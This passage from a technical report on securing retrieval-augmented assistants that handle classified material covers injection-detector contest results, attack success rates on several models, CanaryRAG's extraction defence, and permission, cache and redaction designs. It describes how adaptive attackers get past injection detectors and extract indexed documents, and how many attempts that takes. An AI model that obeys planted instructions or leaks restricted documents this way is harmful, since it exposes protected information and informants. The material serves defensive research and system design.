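| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 89.6% | 159 | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 506 | 31.8% |
| Spotlighting | n/a | n/a | n/a | 52.9% |
| All together | n/a | n/a | n/a | 16.6% |

Microsoft's Prompt Shield, a commercial product, was the weakest detector. An updated version did only slightly better, at 67.8% and 48.7%. Work emails contain many instructions, and "please send the figures by Friday" has the same wording whether it is meant for a colleague or the assistant. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a better detector would check who the instruction addresses and whether the user asked for the action. An LLM judge can do some of this, but running one on every document takes much more compute than running a classifier.

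Combining the defences helped most. The second phase used stronger defences and only the two simpler retrieval tasks, and nobody got past the full set of defences when GPT-4o mini was the answering model. The organisers had changed the classifier, the judge's instructions, the system prompt and several other things at once, so the contest doesn't show which change mattered. Anderson's warning about failed break-ins applies here too, although this test was far larger than an agency's own staff could run.

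GPT-4o mini was hardest to attack when it read two emails and easier when it read ten, so an agency might gain some protection by retrieving fewer chunks. However, the attacker's email was also in a different position in the two tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Spotlighting appeared to stop nearly every attack on a smaller model, Phi-3, when the context was long. The researchers suspect that Phi-3 couldn't interpret the marked text, in which case it would also have been of little use to an officer.

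### Two sums about error rates

In a later comparison, neither the judge nor the detectors at their strictest settings flagged any of the contest's harmless emails. The organisers had written only about 300 of these, so the result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%.

Because malicious documents are rare, a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of clean documents can still produce far more false alarms than correct detections. For example, if an agency scans 100,000 documents, of which 20 are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 19 malicious documents and 1,000 clean ones.

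malicious documents caught = 0.95 × 20 = 19

malicious documents missed = 20 − 19 = 1

clean documents flagged = 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 2% of the flagged documents are malicious. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flagged document needs about 85 hours to check them all. An agency could accept that when it first indexes a shared drive, but not if it receives 100,000 documents every week. Reviewers who have just cleared fifty harmless files may also stop reading carefully. Any malicious document they miss enters the knowledge base, and in some of the poisoning experiments a single document was enough for the attack to succeed.

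Repeated attempts make a low miss rate less reassuring. If each try has an independent 5% chance of getting through, then over fifty tries

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The contest shows how this can happen even with a good detector. The judge missed only 0.6% of the effective attacks in the first phase, yet nearly a third of the teams that tried to get past it and steal the forecast eventually succeeded. The successful teams needed 506 tries on average. At a miss rate of 0.6%, that many independent tries would give about a 95% chance of at least one miss.

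Real attempts aren't independent. A message similar to one that failed will probably fail too, which helps the agency, but an attacker who learns from each failure improves. Attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated most published defences. The number of attempts and the feedback on each are therefore worth limiting. An outsider who submits a tender gets few attempts and learns little from them. A user with an account can make hundreds, so the assistant should log refused requests and avoid telling the user which check refused them.

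### How well current models resist

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks on models that hadn't taken part. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with reasoning set to high. They worked 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, the model trained specifically to resist injection.

These figures contrast with results on earlier benchmarks, where SecAlign had failed less than 5% of the time and GPT-5 at most 0.2%. Those benchmarks used a few hundred attacks built from templates, and a model trained to resist templates may still be vulnerable to attacks written by people. The contest attacks also worked on other tasks. With GPT-4o, they succeeded 37% of the time against a simple coding assistant, and reworded versions deleted calendar entries in 45% of attempts.

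Newer models resist attacks better. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the contest's techniques, without refining any that failed. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4 mini and ten on GPT-5.2. An attacker who revised the failed attempts would presumably succeed more often.

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, including a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic says resistance to injection improved more than anything else it tested in the model's behaviour as an agent. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German consultancy ctsd, and from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

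| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Files, emails, web pages and database entries | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's October 2026 results | 2.87% |

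Ranking the two companies from this table would be unwise because the tests differ. ctsd gives Opus 5 a failure rate of 4.8%, more than twice the Gray Swan figure for the same model. The zero is also uncertain, since the true rate could be as high as about 2% even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones.

Both GPT-6 models resisted 99.99% of direct injections in OpenAI's tests, a far higher rate than for indirect injections. This is probably because the application marks which text the user typed, so a model trained on the instruction hierarchy can assign that text the right level of authority. When a document the user has asked about contains an instruction, the model has to determine whether following it is part of the request.

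Published figures often leave out what happens when an attacker keeps trying. In early 2026, VentureBeat reported on a test in which Anthropic varied the number of attempts against a Claude model. The attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight, so most of the later attempts must have failed for the same reasons as the earlier ones. OpenAI and Google published no comparable series at the time. Google's documentation for its Gemini model gave only relative improvements in resistance to injection, which aren't enough for an agency to work out a failure rate.

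Progress since then has been quick. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, gives single-attempt attack success rates of about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% for Claude Mythos Preview on the same 19 scenarios. Mythos Preview's rate stayed near zero after 100 attempts. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card that followed in September, reports a further improvement. Choosing a recent model is probably one of the more effective defences an agency has against injection, and it doesn't require control over retrieval.

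According to the same notes, additional safeguards around Opus 4.6 cut the success rate of browser attacks from 80.41% to 7.43%. An agency that connects its own pipeline to the bare model may have to supply equivalent safeguards itself, which counts against running everything in-house. Safeguards helped less in the test that VentureBeat described, where the attack success rate by the 200th attempt fell from 78.6% to 57.1%.

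### Checks on the answer

Blocking links and images closes one way for an attacker to extract data, without having to recognise the attack. Before displaying an answer, the application removes all images and links, or keeps only those that lead to addresses on an approved list, so the user's browser never contacts an outsider's server. The rule is ordinary code and gives the same result every time, although such filters have failed in products that overlooked one way of writing a link. It also doesn't prevent the text of an answer from revealing restricted information, or an assistant that can send email from leaking data that way.

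Whoever writes the display code can impose this rule, so control over that code clearly helps. Officers lose very little, because an assistant that answers from agency documents seldom needs images from external websites.

A marking scan searches the answer for classification levels and category names. The ports agency could block any answer to Ames that contains "LANTERN" or a paragraph marked Secret. A paraphrase usually drops such markings, and many chunks never had any, so passing the scan is only weak evidence that an answer is safe. The scan may also flag an ordinary sentence about a secret ballot.

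Scanning for classification markings is more useful when files are ingested than when answers are generated, because the software can compare the markings in each file with its label in the index. It can then ask a person to check a file whose first page is marked Secret but which is labelled Unclassified. If an answer still contains a marking above the user's clearance, the agency should suppress the answer and treat the marking as evidence that a label in the index is wrong.

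There are few published tests of link blocking and marking scans. Most of the output-side methods in Mu and colleagues' review of 152 papers are of other kinds, such as adding random noise to protect individual records.

Researchers have paid more attention to matching answers against the retrieved text, which roughly halved the leakage from a disguised command in the LeakDojo experiments. In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why better matching is unlikely to solve the problem. An attacker can evade a filter that compares wording by having the model change the wording, while a filter that compares meaning will also flag good answers, because they have the same meaning as their sources.

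Matching also can't detect a secret that has been encoded in another form, as when an assistant suggests a meeting on 7 May because revenue was $7 million. It also blocks legitimate quotations from the travel manual.

### CanaryRAG

In April 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a different signal. Their system, CanaryRAG, is based on a technique from software security. Some programs store a known value, called a canary, next to sensitive data in memory. Normal operation never changes this value, so if it changes, something has overwritten that part of memory and the program stops.

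CanaryRAG inserts canaries, which are random strings of characters, at the start of sentences in the retrieved chunks when the system assembles the context. The index itself is unchanged. If Cole asks which informants know a certain captain, the model uses the reports to answer in ordinary sentences and leaves out the canaries. But if somebody makes the model copy the reports, it copies the canaries too. The software holds back each short stretch of the answer until it has checked it together with the next, and stops the answer when it finds a canary.

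An attacker who knows about the canaries will try to keep them out of the answer. CanaryRAG therefore sends the question to a small second model at the same time, along with one of the retrieved chunks and an instruction to reproduce that chunk's canaries. An ordinary question about a captain doesn't stop the second model from doing this. If too many canaries are missing from its output, the user's question has probably suppressed them, and CanaryRAG raises an alarm. A successful attack has to keep the canaries out of the main answer without disturbing the second model.

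The researchers tested this on three systems, each with 500 chunks and a small open model. They used two adaptive extraction attacks from LeakDojo and allowed up to 1,500 queries. To make the attacks stronger, they started each with ten questions on the collection's subject. A chunk counted as recovered if the answer closely matched both its wording and its meaning. For comparison, they tested a summariser and RAGFort, which reorganises the index to separate topics and limits how much detail the model reveals.

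| Collection | Attack | No defence | Summariser | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | Pirates of the RAG | 97.4% | 76.0% | 50.2% | 1.6% |
| Medical conversations | RAG-Thief | 73.4% | 65.4% | 37.8% | 2.4% |
| Wikipedia | Pirates of the RAG | 78.4% | 67.0% | 42.4% | 5.4% |
| Wikipedia | RAG-Thief | 49.6% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 8.8% |
| Biomedical questions | Pirates of the RAG | 71.0% | 43.0% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
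| Biomedical questions | RAG-Thief | 63.4% | 29.4% | 38.0% | 0.2% |

Averaged over the six tests, CanaryRAG cut recovery by about 96%, while a reranker made almost no difference. In CanaryRAG's worst result, the attacker still recovered 44 of 500 chunks (8.8%). These figures are for a system that lets the attacker continue after every alarm, which no sensible operator would allow.

CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.08% to 0.15% of ordinary questions and hardly changed the quality of the answers. If an agency's staff ask 100,000 questions a day, 80 to 150 answers would be interrupted. Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms. If the limit is three alarms in 100 questions and the false alarm rate is 0.15%, an honest user has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being blocked, assuming the alarms are independent. An attacker whose queries each have a 94% chance of raising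 an alarm would reach the limit after three or four queries.

The researchers measured that 94% only on the medical system, against attackers who knew about the canaries. CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of ordinary copying attempts, and 94.1% and 95.6% of attempts in two adapted attacks. Without the second model, detection of the adapted attacks fell to 51.8% and 23.4%. The researchers wrote both the defence and the adapted attacks, so a contest like LLMail-Inject would be a harder test.

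The second model runs alongside the first, so users waited about as long as before. However, total computation rose to 1.9 times that of the undefended systems, which is more than the small overhead the paper describes. The extra computation would be proportionally smaller with a large answering model.

Honest requests for exact wording are a more serious problem for an agency. If Ames asks the assistant to quote the hotel rule, the model may well copy the canaries too and set off the alarm. Xie and colleagues assume that legitimate quotation mostly involves public material, which does not need canaries. The ports agency could therefore leave them out of the travel manual, but the informant reports would still need them, even though an analyst may have an equally good reason to want a witness's exact words.

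CanaryRAG is designed to prevent attackers from reconstructing a whole collection, not to protect single facts. The paper argues that paraphrases are of little use to an attacker because they lose too much detail. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to copy a company's product manual, but one short sentence without a canary can reveal which pier has no night guard. The paper advises against putting highly confidential material into any retrieval system.

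Within those limits, the method is suited to catching an authorised user who copies files in bulk. If Cole tried this with the informant reports, CanaryRAG would probably raise an alarm within a few questions. The operator must be able to edit the context and withhold the answer while the model is writing it. An agency with its own pipeline can do both, but a customer of a finished assistant has to wait for the supplier to offer something similar.

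### When the supplier runs the retrieval

Agencies that buy a finished assistant depend on its settings. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a setting that lets an administrator stop Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office suite, from using emails that come from outside the organisation. The setting is off by default. Microsoft released it in public preview in August 2026 and plans to release it generally in February 2027.

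The rule compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own list of domains and doesn't inspect the content of the email. Copilot won't summarise an external email, refer to it or use it in an answer, and a user who looks for it through Copilot sees a notice that the information is restricted. Microsoft's software doesn't have to recognise an injection, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording one. The setting would keep the stranger's email to Cole from reaching the model, but it would also block Bob's request for a meeting date, so Alice would have to write her own reply.

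The setting covers only email. Copilot still uses files in the organisation's shared folders, so a tender that a clerk has saved there reaches the model, whoever wrote it. The rule checks only the sender's domain, so an outsider's text would presumably also get through if a colleague forwarded it or the attacker had taken over a staff account.

Administrators can choose which users the policy applies to. The ports agency could turn it on for Cole and leave it off for staff who answer letters from the public all day. Cole then could not ask Copilot about any outside email, even a harmless one from a shipping company about tomorrow's arrivals.

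With its own index, the agency could write a narrower rule. It already records where each chunk came from, so it could let Cole's assistant read outside email except in conversations that have retrieved an informant report. The same rule could cover tenders and letters in shared folders. The agency would have to write the rule, test it and keep the record of sources accurate. Until it did, Cole would have less protection than a Copilot customer who had turned the setting on.

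## Designs and tests for enforcing permissions across classification levels

A rule that treats Cole's searches differently from Ames's works only if the search service has the identity and current read permissions of the person searching. Many systems lose one of these between the login page and the index.

### One query from login to answer

Suppose Cole asks which pier smugglers are likely to use next week.

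1. Cole logs in, and the login service issues a signed token that identifies Cole and soon expires.
2. The application sends the question and the token to the search service, which checks the signature. Nothing Cole types can change the identity in the token.
3. The search service looks up Cole's current clearance, categories and groups in the agency's directory.
4. It excludes every chunk whose label Cole's clearance doesn't dominate or whose ACL omits Cole. That leaves the travel manual, the inspection timetable, the smuggling assessment and the informant reports.
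5. The search ranks the remaining chunks, and the application passes the best ones to the model.
6. The application labels the answer Secret, LANTERN, because the context included an informant report. It logs who asked, which chunks the model received and which permissions applied.

The log also needs a label. Cole's question may name an informant, so a technician without access to LANTERN shouldn't be able to read the log entry.

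A system that searches through a service account with full access does not pass on Cole's identity at the second step. It becomes a confused deputy, and Ames can search the informant reports. The database logs every search under the service account, so an investigator cannot tell Ames's search from Cole's.

Developers often keep the service account and have the application attach a filter for each user. This works only if every query includes the filter. A developer who later adds a "related documents" button and forgets the filter opens the whole index to everyone who presses the button. If the search service rejects any request without a user's token, the same mistake produces an error message.

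Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can apply the rule themselves through row-level security, which checks each row against the current user's permissions. The application can identify the user through a setting on its database connection. Applications reuse connections to save time, and tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog on software engineering, warns that a connection that still has the last user's setting will run the next query with the wrong permissions. Ames could then search with Cole's permissions. The application only has to reset the setting after each request to prevent this, but the blog mentions production incidents at experienced companies, without giving details.

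### Permissions that go out of date

Ingestion software usually copies each document's ACL into the index, because checking permissions for a million chunks in the original file store during a search would take too long. The copy becomes outdated when someone changes the original ACL.

Suppose the agency removes Brandt from the pier security survey's ACL at nine in the morning, and the index copies permissions once a day, at midnight. Brandt can't open the file after nine but can get its contents from the assistant for another fifteen hours. If changes happen at random times, the average delay is twelve hours. The same delay applies when an official raises a document from Confidential to Secret or deletes it.

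Storing groups instead of names in the index solves part of the problem. For example, the survey's ACL might admit the group "pier security", whose members the search service looks up each time someone asks a question. Removing Brandt from the group then takes effect at once, but replacing the group on the survey's ACL would not take effect until the ACL is next copied to the index.

A second check can catch documents that the copied permissions wrongly allow. The search uses the copied permissions to narrow the index, and the application then checks the few documents it is about to give the model against their permissions in the file store. This is quick for ten documents. If one fails, the system drops it and takes the next result. The second check can't restore a document that the first wrongly excluded, so someone who gained access this morning may still have to wait until tomorrow, which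 is inconvenient but doesn't expose any documents.

### Filtering before or after the search

Post-filtering is easy to add to an existing system because the search runs as usual and any results the user isn't permitted to read are then discarded. It works badly for people who can read only a small part of the index. If a user can read 2% of the chunks and access is unrelated to relevance, filtering the top 20 results leaves an average of 0.4 chunks.

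permitted results on average = 20 × 0.02 = 0.4

chance of no permitted result = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

Two searches in three return nothing, even though the index may hold a good answer that the user is allowed to read. The system would have to retrieve 250 chunks to get five permitted ones on average, and about 460 to get at least five in 95% of searches.

Whether a user may read a document is usually related to how relevant it is to their query, which helps some users and hurts others. Brandt mostly asks about smuggling and is allowed to read most of what the agency has on it, so the filter keeps most of Brandt's results. When Ames asks about an informant, nearly all of the closest matches are forbidden, and the filter removes them.

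Removing restricted results after the search can also reveal that they exist. If Ames normally gets 20 results but gets three for a question about a particular captain, Ames can infer that the index holds restricted material about that captain. Pre-filtering limits the search to documents Ames may read, so restricted material doesn't affect the number of results. Özgür and Uygun propose filtering before the search in their design.

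Pre-filtering is hard to build for large indexes because they don't compare a question with every chunk. The usual kind of index, HNSW, links each chunk to similar ones. A search follows these links toward the question and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. If the search skips forbidden chunks entirely, it may lose the only path to a permitted one and miss a document that the officer was entitled to see.

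Several methods address this problem. ACORN, a modified form of HNSW, gives each chunk more links so that the permitted ones stay connected. When a user may read only a few chunks, the system can ignore the links and compare the question with each permitted chunk directly, which misses nothing. A system can also build separate indexes for different groups of readers. These make searches fast and mistakes less likely, but a document that ten groups may read has to be stored ten times.

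### Measured speed, storage and recall

In *HONEYBEE*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) look for a compromise between one shared index and a separate index for every role. Their system divides the collection into partitions and copies some chunks into several of them, up to a storage limit that the operator sets. A small table records which partitions each user needs. The system searches those partitions, removes results the user may not see from each, and merges the rest.

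The researchers tested it on a million rows of Wikipedia text, with 1,000 simulated users, 100 roles and ten results per search. They compared it with one shared index filtered by PostgreSQL's row-level security, which in this setup acts as a post-filter. They held recall, the share of the best permitted matches that a search finds, at 0.95. The storage figures below are multiples of the shared index's size.

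| Simulated permissions | Average share a user may read | Storage with one index per role | HoneyBee's speed against the shared index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of departments | 3.6% | 3.5× | 6× as fast with 1.4× the storage |
| Assigned at random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 1.3× as fast with 1.9× the storage |
| Two layers of roles, up to three per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | Over 2× as fast with about 3× the storage |
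| Two layers of roles, up to nine per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | Little to gain |

HoneyBee does best when access follows an organisation's structure, because the same chunks then tend to go to the same people, a pattern that random permissions lack. In the last row, users could read more than a quarter of the collection, and even a full index for every role was hardly faster than filtering a shared one. Building an index for every combination of roles took 74 to 408 times the storage in the three tests where users could hold several roles.

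The paper's best-known result is from its 2026 version, in which HoneyBee was 13.5 times as fast as row-level security and used 1.24 times the memory. Each search in that test returned 100 results, and the post-filter had to check more than 3,000 candidates to keep recall up. For an assistant that gives its model five or ten chunks, the results would probably be closer to those in the table.

At a recall of 0.95, a system that should return ten permitted chunks per search misses an average of one chunk every two searches. This doesn't expose anything, but the missing chunk could be the one that says the hotel rate changed.

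Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, explain how forbidden chunks slow a search down. They define an inflation factor:

inflation = chunks in the index ÷ chunks in it that the user may read (rounded up)

If a user may read only 2% of an index, a search that would normally keep 100 candidates has to keep 50 times as many, or 5,000, to find 100 that the user is permitted to read.

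Their system, Veda, starts by grouping chunks that have exactly the same readers. In the ports agency, the travel manual and the inspection timetable form one group, because all three officers may read both. Each of the other four documents forms its own group. Cole's search covers three groups: the one open to everybody, the smuggling assessment and the informant reports. Giving each officer a separate index would mean storing eleven document copies in total instead of six.

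A system with many readers would have too many small groups, so Veda copies or merges some of them within a storage limit. It first searches groups that contain only permitted chunks. By the time it reaches a mixed group, it already has good results and can stop early if nothing there is closer to the query.

In tests on three datasets, Veda was 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee at the same storage limits. Each user in the tests had only one role, and Veda's researchers ran HoneyBee themselves. They also found that a shared index with a post-filter takes less computation when a user may read most of the collection, which agrees with the last row of Zhong and colleagues' table. An agency could reasonably use a shared index with a post-filter for the travel manual and another method for the informant reports.

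Both systems let a person with two roles read whatever either role may read. Classification requires a reader to satisfy the level, the category and the ACL together. If an agency made "Secret" and "LANTERN" two ordinary roles, Brandt's Secret role would be enough to open the informant reports. To prevent this, the agency would have to work out each document's final list of readers first and build its groups from those lists. A police force with thousands of separately controlled case files might end up with far more groups than these tests covered.

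Removing chunks from a large HNSW index can cut its links and force the agency to rebuild it, but in a partitioned index the damage is limited to a few partitions. Computing Veda's partitions for a million chunks took between 77 seconds and 22 minutes. A simplified version took two to four seconds and searched nearly as fast, which would suit an agency whose staff change posts every week.

With some products, separate indexes are the only option. Amazon's DynamoDB database lets customers restrict which items and attributes each user may read. According to its documentation, those restrictions don't apply to vector searches, and customers must grant or refuse access to a whole index. An agency that already protects individual records in DynamoDB would lose that protection if it added a vector index over them and let everyone search it.

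An agency that rents its index from an outside company may also want to hide the contents from that company. In one approach, the agency applies a different secret transformation to the embeddings under each access policy. A question transformed for one policy finds only chunks transformed the same way. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) confirms that this can separate policies and keep the search useful, but finds that someone who holds the stored embeddings may be able to tell which policy a document falls under. The hosting company couldn't read the informant reports, but it might learn how many chunks belong to LANTERN and when the agency added them.

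### When the system follows links between documents

Some systems combine vector search with a knowledge graph, which records the people, companies and places in a collection and links each one to every chunk that mentions it. If Ames asks when a certain ship is due for inspection, the vector search finds the timetable. The system then looks up the ship in the graph and adds other chunks that mention it. This can help with questions whose answers are spread over several documents, but the added chunks may include parts of the informant reports if those mention the ship.

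*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) measured how often this happens. In the test systems, the vector search checked permissions before ranking, and the graph step didn't check them again. Thornton used three collections and gave each document an owning group and a sensitivity level. The user in each test belonged to one group and had the second-lowest of four clearance levels.

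| Collection | Queries that brought in forbidden items | Forbidden items per query | After a check at the graph step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic company documents | 95.4% | 16.0 | 0 |
| 50,000 Enron emails | 69.5% | 7.1 | 0 |
| 887 sections of company annual reports | 8.5% | 0.4 | 0 |

Vector search alone retrieved nothing forbidden on any of the three. These were ordinary questions, with no attack on the system. Planting nine to twenty chunks to exploit the links raised the rate on the synthetic documents only from about 95% to 100%.

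Every leak went from a permitted chunk to something it mentioned, and from there to a forbidden chunk. Shared staff names caused many of the leaks, but in more than half of the leaking queries the link was less distinctive, such as a date or a sum of money. Annual reports leaked least, probably because their standard wording creates fewer distinctive links between companies. Informant reports and smuggling files, which repeatedly mention the same ships and people, would likely leak more, as the emails did.

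A better embedding model raised the leak rate on the synthetic documents from 95.4% to 99.4%, because it found more relevant chunks and those mentioned more names for the graph step to follow. An agency that upgrades its search could therefore increase a leak it doesn't know about.

These figures measure what reached the model. How much of it appeared in the answers depended on the model and the document collection. Thornton's score for the extent to which leaked names appeared in the answers was 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic documents and 0.08 for GPT-5.2 on the emails.

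The fix was to recheck permissions on everything the graph step had found. This removed every forbidden item on all three collections and added less than a millisecond. It also removed much permitted material. On the synthetic documents, the average context fell from 94 permitted items to 56, still well above the ten that the vector search found alone.

Most of that loss came from the entries for people, companies and places, which belonged to no group and so failed the check. Thornton says that removing them broke the path to forbidden chunks. In his implementation, however, the system follows all the links before it checks the results, so checking the chunks alone would have removed the forbidden ones. Dropping the entries is still worthwhile because each one comes with a few of its relationships, and an entry that links a captain to an informant is itself a secret. An agency could give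 each relationship the label of its source document and keep only the ones the user may see.

Thornton also changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels at random, and the check still prevented all leaks. But the check relied mainly on which group owned a document, and he did not change the ownership labels. In an agency that relies mainly on classification levels, a Secret chunk mislabelled Unclassified would pass the check.

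### Redacting before the model answers

Permission checks apply to whole chunks, but a chunk often mixes harmless and sensitive text. A user might be allowed to know that a delivery is expected at Pier 4 but not who reported it. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) proposes removing the sensitive parts from retrieved text before the model generates an answer.

An official writes the rules in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients". When the system builds its index, it attaches each rule to the chunks whose meaning is closest to it. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the chunks, collects their rules and keeps the most relevant rules. A language model then redacts the chunks without seeing the question. The model that writes the answer receives only the redacted text, so the user's instructions can't make it reveal what was removed.

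The researchers tested two kinds of redaction, one that rephrases the text and one that cuts out specific phrases. They compared both with a system that gave the model the full text and told it in the prompt what to withhold. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer obeyed. Completeness measures how much of the harmless information the answer kept.

| Method | Privacy, ordinary question | Privacy, injected instruction | Completeness, ordinary question |
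|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Rephrase first | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Cut phrases first | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The paper's claimed improvement of up to 58% is in percentage points, the difference between 0.20 and 0.78. Without an attack, the improvement was about 32 points.

The evidence is limited. The tests used short synthetic articles, two small open models and a single handwritten injection that asked for the full context. The score counts a rule as broken only if certain words appear in the answer, so it misses paraphrased secrets. Al Masoud and colleagues assume that nobody has planted instructions in the documents. A planted instruction could switch off the redaction, because the redacting model has to read the document first.

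Even taken at face value, a privacy score of 0.78 means that about a fifth of the rules failed under attack. That might be tolerable for a first draft that a records officer will check, but not for protecting an informant's name. Even better redaction wouldn't stop users from inferring identities, because the search runs on the original text. If Ames asks what a named captain was fined for and the answer begins "A man failed to declare", Ames can guess who the man is.

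In the first row of the table, an instruction in the prompt was the only protection. The models broke half the rules without an attack and four-fifths under attack. The rules concerned kinds of information, not user roles, but a prompt that says "this user is cleared to Confidential" also depends on the model following instructions. It also requires the model to identify the label of every sentence in the context. Current models would probably comply far more often than these small ones did, but they would still be reading text that the user is not cleared to see.

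The survey by Xu and colleagues includes AC-RAG, a 2025 design by Chen, Tackman and colleagues that combines access control with retrieval for sensitive patient profiles. The paper's title calls the design a proof of concept, so it offers little guidance on how well it would work with thousands of users and several classification levels.

### Designs that cross classification levels

An agency with classified documents usually has physically separate networks, and its assistant has to work within that separation. A hospital, by contrast, can keep all its records on one network and rely on software to control who can read which records.

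Suppose the ports agency has one network for each of its three levels and installs a separate assistant on each. The Confidential network cannot reach the Secret index, so neither a clever question nor a forgotten filter can show Ames the smuggling assessment. The Secret network also has no route to the internet, so if a poisoned document makes the assistant write private text into an image address, the image request cannot reach an outside server.

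Separate networks only enforce classification levels, so Brandt could still read the informant reports. Each index therefore needs category labels and an ACL for every document.

The arrangement is also inconvenient. Answering Cole's question about next week's pier requires both the Confidential timetable and the Secret assessment. Without a transfer between networks, Cole would have to consult two assistants and combine their answers by hand.

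Low-to-high transfer solves this by copying documents up to the Secret network, so the Secret index also holds the timetable and Cole gets one answer. The link can be a data diode, hardware that lets data move up to the Secret network but not back down. The agency has to keep the copies up to date, but a diode carries no acknowledgements, so the lower network can't confirm that a correction arrived. Permission changes also have to be sent over the link, or the Secret index will keep using an old ACL.

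Moving documents to a higher classification level also moves any text that outsiders have written in them. Mu and colleagues note that an identity check before the search doesn't stop instructions planted in a low-classified document. On an isolated network, those instructions can't easily send anything to their author, but they can still change an answer or make an assistant with email access send an informant report to the wrong colleague. The agency should screen documents before the transfer and keep a record with each copy of where it came from.

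One index for all levels is simpler to run and keeps every document current. But the index then contains Secret material, as do its embeddings, backups and administrators' screens, so it must be on a network approved for the highest level it holds. People at lower levels could use it only through a connection between networks, and a fault in the filter would expose everything at once. The Anderson panel's objection to shared systems applies here if the search service is too large to test completely. A single index makes more sense within one network, where everybody is cleared to at least that network's level and the filter enforces only categories and ACLs.

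Labelling each paragraph separately lets people read more of what they are entitled to. Executive Order 13526 already requires American agencies to mark which portions of a classified document are classified and at what level. If 30 of the 40 paragraphs in a classified smuggling assessment are marked unclassified, giving each chunk its own paragraph's label instead of the whole document's would let far more people search those 30.

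Chunking has to follow the document's classification markings. A chunk that runs from an unclassified paragraph into a Secret one is Secret, and a chunk without a marking should take the label of the whole document. Some systems add the document's title or a short summary to every chunk to improve search, so if the title is Secret, every chunk becomes Secret too. Unclassified paragraphs, read together, may also reveal what the classified ones are about. A cautious agency might use paragraph labels to label answers on the Secret network and have a person decide whether to release anything to a lower network.

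### Why release to a lower level needs a person

Suppose Brandt uses the smuggling assessment to write one sentence for Ames: "Please move Thursday's inspection to Pier 4." The labelling rule makes the sentence Secret, but it may be fit to send as Confidential. Whoever decides has to know why Pier 4 matters, who else knows, and what a smuggler could work out from the change.

Software can help a reviewer by rejecting files with hidden text, searching for markings and codenames, and converting documents to plain text so that the reviewer sees everything the recipient will get. It can't recognise a disguised secret. A second language model might catch more, but the text it reads could contain instructions for it.

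Fixed formats reduce the risk of leaks. If the only message allowed downward is a pier number and an hour, a simple program can check that both values are valid. With twelve piers and 24 hours, each message has 288 possible values, so it can carry only about eight bits. An attacker who controlled the assistant could still leak information this way, but spelling out a name would take many odd-looking changes to the timetable.

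A reviewer needs to see the source passages next to the draft and must have the authority to downgrade the information. To keep the reviews careful, the agency could limit how many releases an officer may request.

### Caches, chat histories and file titles

A system can check every search correctly and still leak through the features around it.

To save money, many applications store recent answers and reuse them when a question is repeated. If Cole asks which pier smugglers will use and Ames then asks the same thing, a cache that compares only the questions gives Ames an answer based on the informant reports, because the application skips the search and its permission check. The simplest fix is a separate cache for each user. A shared cache must store the sources of each answer and check them against the new reader's permissions before reusing it.

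Chat histories have the same problem when a user's access changes. If Cole leaves the LANTERN programme on Tuesday, Monday's conversation still contains the answer Cole received that day. When Cole reopens it, the application should recheck Cole's access to the sources and hide any answer that Cole is no longer allowed to read. Without that check, the old answer also goes back into the context when Cole asks a follow-up question, and its contents can appear in a new answer with a lower label. If Cole shares the conversation with Brandt, the application has to check Brandt's access as well.

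Users can learn about documents they can't open from citations, titles and counts. A link titled "Payments to informant 14" reveals information by itself, as does a search box that completes a codename or a total that includes withheld results. The application should build titles, suggestions and totals using only documents the user is permitted to see.

Some systems also have a model summarise groups of chunks in advance and put the summaries in the index. Each summary, like an answer, needs a label and an ACL derived from its sources. If the system treats the summary as a new document with default permissions, it copies content from the sources without their access restrictions.

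### Labels on generated files

An assistant's answer often becomes a file, and permission checks at retrieval don't control who opens that file once somebody saves it in a shared folder. Since July 2026, files that Microsoft's Copilot generates have inherited sensitivity labels from the files it used. If Brandt has Copilot turn the smuggling assessment into a briefing, Brandt no longer has to remember to label the briefing.

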